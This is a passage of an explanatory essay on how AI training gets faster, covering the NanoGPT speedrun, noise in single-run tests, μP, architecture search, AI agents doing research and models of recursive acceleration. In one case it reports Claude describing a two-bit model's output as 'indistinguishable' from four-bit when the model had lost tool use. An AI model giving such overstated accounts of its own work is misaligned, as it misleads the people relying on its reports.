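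METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Together, these records made training 31 times faster by March 2026. METR (2026) attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported techniques, 3.0 to substantially adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speedup. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The labels are judgments, made with help from an AI coding tool, and the categories can overlap. Muon is labelled an invention, but it has a 90-year-old calculation at its centre.

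Contestants don't always know why a change works. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a model with a few dozen numbers that control how strongly its parts connect. The program ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of these numbers than with 64. The writer, a contributor who does not work in AI, guesses that the cause is how the chips access memory.

### One idea, from a paper to a record

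Three students on a Yale course set the 81.2-second record after trying a couple of dozen ideas, as one of them recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). The idea that worked, exclusive self-attention (XSA), came from a paper by Zhai. The average that an attention layer computes for each token includes some of the token's own value vector. This may be useless repetition, because the residual connection already carries the token's own information forward.

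XSA removes the part of the attention layer's output that lies along the token's own value vector. If y is the output and v̂ is the value vector scaled to length 1, the new output is y − (y·v̂)v̂. For example, if y = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), the new output is (0, 4).

The students began each test with a single training run, and about a third of their ideas failed at that stage. Halving the width of the feed-forward layer saved about 13 seconds but missed the loss target by 0.04, a huge margin in this contest. A replacement for the normalization layers made the numbers grow uncontrollably.

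A short trial can also reject a good idea. Several new optimizers failed because they rely on running averages that need more than 1,500 steps to settle, and the contest run was shorter than that. They might do well in a longer run. New components also have to compete with old ones that other contestants have tuned for months. The students think this favours additions over replacements, because an addition has no tuned component to beat and only has to improve the result.

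Bugs are another danger. The students set up each new component to have no effect at the start, so the altered model's first outputs had to match the old model's exactly. Several early versions failed this check. Other contestants had missed a different bug for months, until an AI agent found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the settings.

The first version of XSA, in three of the model's layers, missed the target in every run. The students then let each attention head learn how much of the overlap to remove. If a head in the example above removes half, the output is (1.5, 4). By the end of a typical run, the learned fractions ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. The fractions were particularly low in one layer, so the students tried removing XSA from that layer. This brought no improvement, so they kept it there. Adding XSA to three more layers lowered the loss enough to let them shorten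 the training.

The result of an ablation depends on the rest of the recipe. The students also tried letting each head learn how sharply to focus its attention. Training pushed every setting back to about 1 within 200 steps, apparently because other parts of the recipe already had the same effect. The improvements Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapped in a similar way.

The students then ran each main version ten times. These runs used slightly faster chips than the official ones.

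| Version | Training steps | Time | Average loss | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 | 0.0015 |
| Old record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 | 0.0009 |
| XSA | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 | 0.0011 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, and the extra arithmetic for XSA used up about two-thirds of that. The students report a p-value of 0.0014 for XSA's improvement over the old record, but from their figures, that is the p-value for an average loss below 3.28, which the contest requires. With fewer steps, XSA reached a loss close enough to the full-length old record's that the difference could be chance, with a p-value of about 0.2. When both versions had 1,410 steps, XSA's loss was lower by about ten times the uncertainty in the difference, which is strong evidence that XSA helps this model.

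### The best of a hundred useless changes

Suppose a researcher tests 100 changes, none of which has any effect, with one training run each. Random variation makes some look good and others bad. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected result for the best-looking change is:

E[max] = σ ∫ x · 100φ(x)Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.5σ

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from it falls below x. The best of 10 useless changes looks about 1.5σ better than no change, and the best of 1,000 looks about 3.2σ better.

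In the speedrun, σ is about 0.0014, so the best of 100 useless changes would seem to lower the loss by about 0.0035. XSA's real gain, before the students shortened the training, was about 0.0044. From single runs, it would be hard to tell a record-setting change from a useless one that got lucky.

The solution is to rerun the winner with new seeds and ignore the first result. A useless change then has an expected gain of zero, and the average of ten new runs has an uncertainty of only 0.0014/√10, or about 0.0004. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that apparent speedrun gains by the AI models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR checked them carefully.

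Changes that have a real effect also look better than they are, for the same reason. Suppose the true effects of 100 changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.0007, half that of the noise. The best-looking change would seem to lower the loss by about 0.0039, but its true gain would average only about 0.0008, a fifth of that. A researcher who picks it has probably found a useful change, but it will probably help less than the test suggested.

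New seeds can't fix every kind of selection error. Every speedrun record since 2024 has used the same test text, so contestants may have gradually selected changes that suit that text. The public history also leaves out most of the failures. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, and The Decoder reports that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR estimated that each 1% of speedup took very roughly 16 hours of human effort.

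### Gains that shrink or disappear

A change that works reliably in one program can do nothing in another. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), the comparison within one code base in which SwiGLU did well. They trained dozens of modified models on the same web text and tested them on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. They kept the number of parameters or the amount of computation about equal where they could, and repeated a shortened version of each training run five times to measure how much the results varied by chance.

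Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either small changes or came from people working in the same code base. Mistakes in copying the designs probably don't explain this, because many of the original inventors checked the code. Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because Narang and colleagues used the standard model's settings to test the designs. They did retune one design, the Universal Transformer, but only two of the 25 settings they tried beat its first result. They suspected that many published gains depend on details of the program in which researchers first measured them.

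Researchers had claimed that various new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They compared ten optimizers, each tuned separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text usually considered best for a model's size. The best of the new optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times faster on the largest.

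Much of the advantage that disappeared had come from comparisons with weak baselines. With one common recipe, choosing a better learning rate for AdamW made a small model train up to twice as fast, as big a gain as any claimed for a new optimizer. Wen and colleagues also found that stopping early could give the wrong winner, because the optimizers' ranking sometimes changed near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

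Results from small models sometimes hold in larger ones. Jordan scaled the October 2024 speedrun program up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233 of computing instead of $576. He still expects some of the speedrun's tricks to fail in larger models, particularly those that force extra structure on the network, such as softcapping.

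Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used Muon to train much larger models. Its researchers first had to change the size of Muon's steps. After Muon evens out an update matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry is about 1/√max(A, B), so weights in large matrices hardly move. Moonshot multiplied the learning rate by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the steps about as large as AdamW's. PyTorch now offers both the original scaling and Moonshot's, which can reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW, according to the documentation.

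In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.1-fold speedup that Wen and colleagues found. The two groups used different models, data and tuning, and training a leading model several times with each optimizer to settle the matter would cost too much. Moonshot also found a problem that the speedrun had not revealed. In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, some attention scores climbed past 1,000, which can make training unstable. The team added a step that shrinks the query and key weights when this happens, then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. K2's success shows that Muon can work at that size, but not how much worse AdamW would have done.

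### Is it alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He pointed out that alchemists had made real advances in metalworking, glass and dyes, but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He didn't mind alchemy in photo-sharing apps, but he objected to it in systems that affect health care and public debate.

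One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's outputs across a group of training examples. It sped up training, and researchers routinely said it did so by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that the field had accepted this explanation with hardly any evidence. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems to show why such techniques worked.

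Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them, as when the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, partly for lack of theory.

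Both had a point. The history LeCun cited supports using methods that nobody understands yet, but Rahimi's complaint was mostly about explanations that nobody had tested. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT ran the kind of experiment Rahimi had asked for. They added random noise after batch normalization so that the inputs to each layer kept shifting, and the network still trained almost as well. The popular explanation, that batch normalization works by keeping those inputs stable, was probably wrong, but the method remained useful.

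Rahimi, D. Sculley and two colleagues made a more practical case in *Winner's Curse?* (2018). They described older methods that beat their supposed successors once properly tuned, and urged researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods, report ablations and publish negative results. Seven years later, Wen and colleagues found poorly tuned baselines in optimizer research, so the advice had evidently not fixed the problem.

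Jordan's remedy is competition. If a record depends on a badly tuned setting, a rival can tune it and take the record. In support, he quotes Recht, who had shared Rahimi's award: "Artificial intelligence advances by inventing games and gloating to goad others to play". Competition deals well with weak baselines on one small model but, as METR notes, it leaves open whether a trick will help a model a thousand times larger.

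The contributor behind much of the speedrun's 2025 progress began by trying to predict which ideas would succeed. Now he checks only that an idea is plausible before testing it, and tries to explain the result afterwards. This approach makes sense when a test takes two or three minutes, but it is much less practical when a single run takes months.

### A rule that came from theory

In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out on paper the maximal update parameterization (μP), the method from the first section for reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one.

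Each neuron in a layer multiplies its n inputs by weights and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. If the inputs are about 1 in size, starting weights of about 1/√n keep the output about 1 in size at any width.

In the first training step, however, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, η. For a single training example, these changes all push the sum in the same direction, so the output changes by about ηn, where n is the number of inputs. With η = 0.001, the output changes by about 0.26 for 256 inputs and about 4.1 for 4,096 inputs, which is much more than the original value. Dividing the learning rate by 16, the ratio of the two widths, brings the larger change back to 0.26. μP applies this kind of reasoning to every layer, with different rules for the first and last.

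In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues applied the idea by tuning the settings of a 40-million-parameter model and transferring them to a GPT-3-style model with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model did better than the published results for the original GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. Trying many learning rates on the full model would have taken many times more compute than the training itself.

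The method's derivation deals only with width, and settings that prevent memorisation, such as dropout, do not transfer reliably. In 2024 Lucas Lingle tested the method on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it gave a nearly optimal learning rate in most set-ups but not all. The same year, Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an ordinary network could also reuse settings from a smaller one if each kind of layer had its own rule for the learning rate, and that this sometimes worked better than μP. They derived these rules in a similar way, then trained thousands of models to find the best version.

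## Trial and error run by programs and AI agents

The testing cycle is regular enough for a program to run it. Given a starting design and a way to score it, the program repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the current best design.
2. Train a model with the change, within a fixed limit on time or compute.
3. Score the trained model.
4. Keep the change if the score improves, and otherwise go back to the previous design.

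Researchers have used loops like this on neural networks since the late 1980s. The first step has changed most. Older programs chose from options that people had written, while recent ones use a language model that can read papers and rewrite the training code.

### Choosing from a menu

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google made the method famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A small recurrent network, the controller, wrote out each design one choice at a time: the height of the filters in a layer, their width, how many there were, and so on. Another program trained the design on small photographs in ten categories and turned its accuracy on held-back photographs into a reward, R. The controller's parameters then moved in the direction

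(1/m) Σₖ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(designₖ)

where m is the number of designs in a batch, P is the probability the controller gave to each design, and b is an average of recent rewards. A design with an above-average reward becomes more likely, and one with a below-average reward becomes less likely. The controller gets no information about why a design did well.

The search trained 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. A later paper by Zoph and others reported that the search took 28 days, or about 61 years for a single processor. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points less than a comparable human-designed network.

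Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the part that an LSTM repeats for every token. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. Its best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on news text, 3.6 better than the previous record. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model just as uncertain. But the search covered only recurrent cells, so it could not have produced the Transformer, which appeared a few months later and had no recurrence.

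Zoph and Le reported that their controller beat random search. Other researchers then cut the computing needed for a search about a thousandfold by having all candidate designs share one set of weights, and the advantage over random search mostly disappeared. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same menu as DARTS, a leading search method. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the news text, compared with 55.7 for DARTS (lower is better). *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) found that several leading methods did about as well on average as random picks. Sharing weights made it hard to tell good designs from bad ones. Researchers had also filled the menus with parts that already worked, so even a random combination was usually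 decent.

### Letting a language model write the changes

A language model can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, starts with a program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores the first. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and prompts a Gemini model to suggest edits, including a few other good versions in the prompt for ideas. It then scores the edited program and stores it. The database keeps a variety of versions as well as the best one, so a version that scores lower now can still lead to something better. When the team had Gemini edit the original program every time, without building on stored versions, the results were worse.

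AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. A computer can check such a method exactly, without training anything, so the evaluator made no errors.

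The effect on AI training was smaller. Google reports that AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That implies the operation originally took only about a twentieth of the training time.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy, whose code was the starting point for the NanoGPT speedrun, published a much simpler loop called autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an AI agent worked on 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent edited the code, trained the model for up to five minutes, and kept the edit if the loss fell. In two days it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and reported that its training time fell by 11%.

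A loop like this will keep some changes by luck. Suppose none of the 700 changes has an effect, each gets one noisy training run, and the loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If the starting score counts as the first, the nth score has a 1/n chance of being the best yet, so the expected number of changes kept is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about six.

Lucky scores also make it harder for real improvements to pass. By the end of this imaginary search, the best score would be about 3.1 standard deviations better than the design's true performance. A change with a real gain of two standard deviations would then pass only about one time in seven. The 11% is better evidence than the count of 20, because it comes from a new test on a different model.

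Some of the improvements corrected Karpathy's oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing multiplier in the attention layers. Without one, a model that keeps its queries and keys at a fixed length may be unable to focus sharply, because its attention scores stay too close together. The agent also found a group of weights to which Karpathy had not applied regularization, a technique that discourages memorising.

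Karpathy has acknowledged that the agent mostly tunes settings unless its instructions are more specific. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in the speedrun. It produced more tuning but also new pieces of architecture, such as a gate that mixes some of the previous token's information into the current one. Training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. According to Kahn, he replied that the older kind of search was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The agent can indeed make a far wider range of changes, but a conventional search program may well be faster and cheaper for choosing a learning rate or a batch size.

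Whatever the score leaves out can get worse without anyone noticing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes one case on his blog. The developer Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to fit a very large model onto a laptop, partly by storing most of its weights in two bits each. In its write-up, Claude called the output "indistinguishable" from that of a four-bit version, though Willison thought the write-up gave too little detail about the tests. Woods later found that the two-bit model could no longer use tools properly, and he switched to four bits.

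### Ten thousand runs on the speedrun

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools for them, tested AI agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about 10,000 runs over two weeks by two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing.

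In one phase, every idea had to pass a check for novelty, and none that passed improved on the baseline. The agents did much better when they could combine and tune methods people had published, but they still needed a supply of new ones. Both agents had got down to about 3,040 steps when human contestants overtook them. They retook the lead in a later run that borrowed heavily from the human entries.

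The agents also made some of the same mistakes as human researchers. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have dropped good ideas too early. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, although Wen and colleagues had shown that the ranking of optimizers can change as it does. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When staff had Claude thoroughly test removing components, the record improved by about 20 steps.

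Poor testing could have hidden some good new ideas, so the novelty test doesn't show that these models had none. Prime Intellect regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had devised a learning-rate schedule called PowerCool for the speedrun. The Indian Express described it as a power-law cooldown that led to a "significant improvement" in training time. A cooldown is the stretch near the end of training when the learning rate falls. In a simple power-law version, the rate is proportional to (1 − t)ᵖ, where t is the fraction of the cooldown completed. With p = 1 the rate falls in a straight line and halves by the midpoint, while with p = 2 it falls to a quarter by then. Claude's record in May had used a power of 1.2 in its schedule, so PowerCool seems to be a new version of a known kind of component.

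### How much research the agents do

Most figures on automated research inside the large laboratories come from the laboratories themselves. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision.

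Outside researchers have also gathered some evidence. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
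|---|---|---|
| Success on OpenAI research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic (self-reported, with its own models as raters) |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025; could be 1.3 to 3 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
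| Open-ended questions from two unpublished papers | Original authors rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues (independent) |

OpenAI's averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

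The average can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters were monitoring, it would be about 66%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase.

OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

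The agents have a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but they can do only much shorter tasks reliably. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of nine minutes. The success rate an agent needs depends on how easy it is to spot a failure. A loop that scores every attempt can discard the failures, so even a low success rate may be useful. A low rate is much less useful when a person has to spend hours finding out that a finished-looking result is wrong.

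Kirgis and colleagues' case studies are closer to that second situation. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected their results on both questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. The cases suggest that competent engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

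METR assessed the speed of Anthropic as a whole instead of single tasks. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and few contributions were fully autonomous. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

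Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies can also spend money on staff and more experiments.

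### New components or better settings

Automated search has produced at least one widely used component. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a program combine simple mathematical operations into new activation functions. The best was Swish, which Shazeer later used in SwiGLU. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already written down the simplest form of Swish in 2016, but the search showed how useful the function was.

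OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas in their recent models, though some have begun to credit Codex with contributions. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), an account of the November report, describes interviews about two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a modification. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

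These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea in a conversation. Still, a suggestion that makes a failing idea work is more than tuning. The earlier sections describe many such modifications, including the division by √d_k in the Transformer's attention formula.

Agents may also start to propose changes that need no training run. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly. The model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

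### Feedback and the pace of progress

If agents speed up the research that produces better agents, progress could accelerate by itself. How much it accelerates depends partly on the work agents can't do. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean the company progressed 12 times faster. If agents speed up 60% of the work by a factor of 12 and leave the other 40% unchanged, the whole job takes 5% + 40% = 45% of the original time, making it only 2.2 times faster. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would be only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become important bottlenecks, and says compute may also limit progress.

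If AI systems eventually did all the research, the strength of the feedback would depend on how quickly good ideas became harder to find. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort to date doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research per month, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and progress slows.

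Nobody knows r well enough to say which will happen. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The formula also assumes that more thinking can replace more experiments. If agents have to wait for training runs, the feedback will be weaker.

Automation could make progress steadier by increasing the number of useful changes found each year. If a laboratory finds an average of 25 useful changes a year, each independent of the others, chance alone will typically move the yearly total up or down by about five, or 20%. With an average of 2,500 changes a year, the variation is about 50, or 2%.

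But changes that the same agent proposes are not independent. When a laboratory upgrades the model behind its agents, all its search loops may improve at once, and if they all draw on the same limited set of ideas, they may all stall when it runs out. Prime Intellect's agents progressed unevenly in this way, advancing again after they took in new human methods. The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised some of the people best placed to expect it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

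## Why searching combinations gives irregular gains

An agent that runs hundreds of experiments is searching through combinations of components. Economists and mathematicians studied this kind of search long before AI agents existed, mostly to explain how technology advances. In their models, a search can run at a steady pace and still produce uneven gains. How uneven the gains are depends largely on how much better the rare best combinations are than the merely good ones.

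### Inventions as combinations

The economist Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* that people make new technologies by combining existing ones. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, illustrate the idea with GPS, which combines atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. Atomic clocks in turn combine lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers. AlexNet was also a combination, and most of its parts existed before 2012.

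Patents allow a large-scale check of this, because the US Patent Office uses about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each one new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) counted these codes for patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% carry at least two. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an old one. That ratio hardly changed in two centuries. New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, so most later inventions came from rearranging technologies that already had a code. The codes leave out a patent's ordinary parts, so they probably understate how much inventors reuse.

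*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) built an economic model on the same idea. It compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones, which it can then cross again. Its main conclusion was that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, because there will always be plenty of possible ideas.

In AI, too, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test in full. If a researcher can switch each of 30 optional changes to a training program on or off, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. At five minutes a test, one computer would need about 10,000 years to try them all.

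### The best of many recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) models how the quality of the best combination found depends on the number tried. Each recipe either includes or omits each of n ingredients, so there are 2ⁿ possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is an independent random draw, and people use only the best one found so far.

Suppose the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−λx). This is an exponential tail, and a larger λ makes very good recipes rarer. Among N recipes, the expected number better than x is N·e^(−λx). The best recipe will typically lie near the point where that number falls to one, which is:

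x = (ln N)/λ

With N = 2ⁿ, this becomes n(ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69n/λ. Each new ingredient therefore adds about 0.69/λ to the best quality, but it also doubles the number of recipes to test. If λ = 1, the best of the 1,024 recipes from ten ingredients has a quality of about 6.9. Doubling that to 13.9 takes twenty ingredients and about a million recipes.

The figure of 0.69/λ is an average, and individual ingredients vary a lot. A new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so the best recipe is equally likely to be old or new. Half of all new ingredients therefore bring no improvement. About one in twenty adds more than 3/λ, over four times the average. Gains vary this much even though every ingredient in the model is equally promising in advance.

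A power-law tail produces much more extreme results. Here the chance that quality exceeds x is x^(−β), and the best of N recipes is typically about N^(1/β). The table compares three kinds of tail. "Typical best" means the value that a single draw has a one-in-N chance of exceeding.

| Tail | Typical best of 1,000 | Typical best of a million | Typical best of a billion | Chance that the next record after a million draws is at least 10% better |
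|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 9% |
| Exponential (λ = 1) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 25% |
| Power law (β = 2) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 83% |

With the exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by 1/λ on average, however high the old one was. Once the record is at 13.8, the next one has about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling it. With the power law, one in four new records at least doubles the previous best and one in a hundred is at least ten times as high, so a handful of draws account for most of the progress.

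How irregular the gains look can depend on the scale used to measure them. Jones points out that if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a power-law tail. AI researchers may report the same improvement as a small drop in loss or as a compute-equivalent gain, which is a ratio. The same set of experiments could therefore show fairly regular gains when measured by loss and a few enormous ones when measured by compute-equivalent gain.

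Jones uses patents to judge which tail fits the economy. If the tail is a power law, each improvement raises productivity by a similar percentage on average, so a constant flow of improvements is enough for steady growth. With a thinner tail, improvements get smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth needs more and more of them. The Patent Office granted American inventors roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which once seemed to support the power law. In 2019 it granted them 186,000. A count of breakthrough patents, identified from their text, also rose more than twentyfold over about a century. Changes in patent law make the raw counts hard to compare, but Jones thinks the evidence favours the thinner tail. That evidence covers the whole economy, though, and a single field could be different.

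### How often a test sets a record

The number of records doesn't depend on the distribution's tail. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, draw N + 1 has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all the earlier ones. The previous section's estimate of lucky improvements is based on this rule.

Counting the first draw as a record, 700 draws yield about 7.1 records on average, typically varying by about two in either direction. Records become rarer as the search goes on. Another 700 draws would yield only about 0.7 more on average, with a 50% chance of none.

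Karpathy's autoresearch agent did much better than this, finding 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. Luck in noisy tests can't easily explain so many, but the agent built each change on the best program so far rather than drawing whole new designs at random.

Suppose a program has 100 switches, each with a right and a wrong position, and half start out right. A researcher who repeatedly flips one switch at random, keeping the flip only if it helps, will have 75 right after about 68 tests on average. A researcher who sets all 100 switches at random for each test has only about one chance in 3.5 million per test of getting 75 or more right.

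The one-at-a-time method also slows down, for a different reason. Half of all flips help at the start, but only one in a hundred helps once 99 switches are right. Progress then stays slow until someone adds a new component, which brings new switches and may change the best positions of the old ones.

Real components also interact, so this method can get stuck. Two changes may each lower the score alone but raise it together, and a researcher who rejects every change that lowers the score will never find the pair. AlphaEvolve's database of varied designs partly addresses this problem.

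Jones's model leaves out this kind of dependence. He expects his results to hold when recipes are somewhat correlated, provided the correlation fades quickly, but he doesn't work out the case in which recipes share most of their ingredients, as successive versions of an AI system do. His formulas are therefore a better guide to how rare completely new and better designs are than to how many small improvements a laboratory will find next month.

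### A long flat stretch, then a steep rise

So far the list of ingredients has come from outside the model. If successful combinations become ingredients themselves, the list can feed its own growth. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study the equation

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + P Σᵢ αⁱ C(M(t), i)

where M(t) is the number of items at step t, μ is the fraction that disappear in each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. The sum runs from i = 1 to 4. P sets the overall rate of success, and α makes larger combinations less likely to produce anything.

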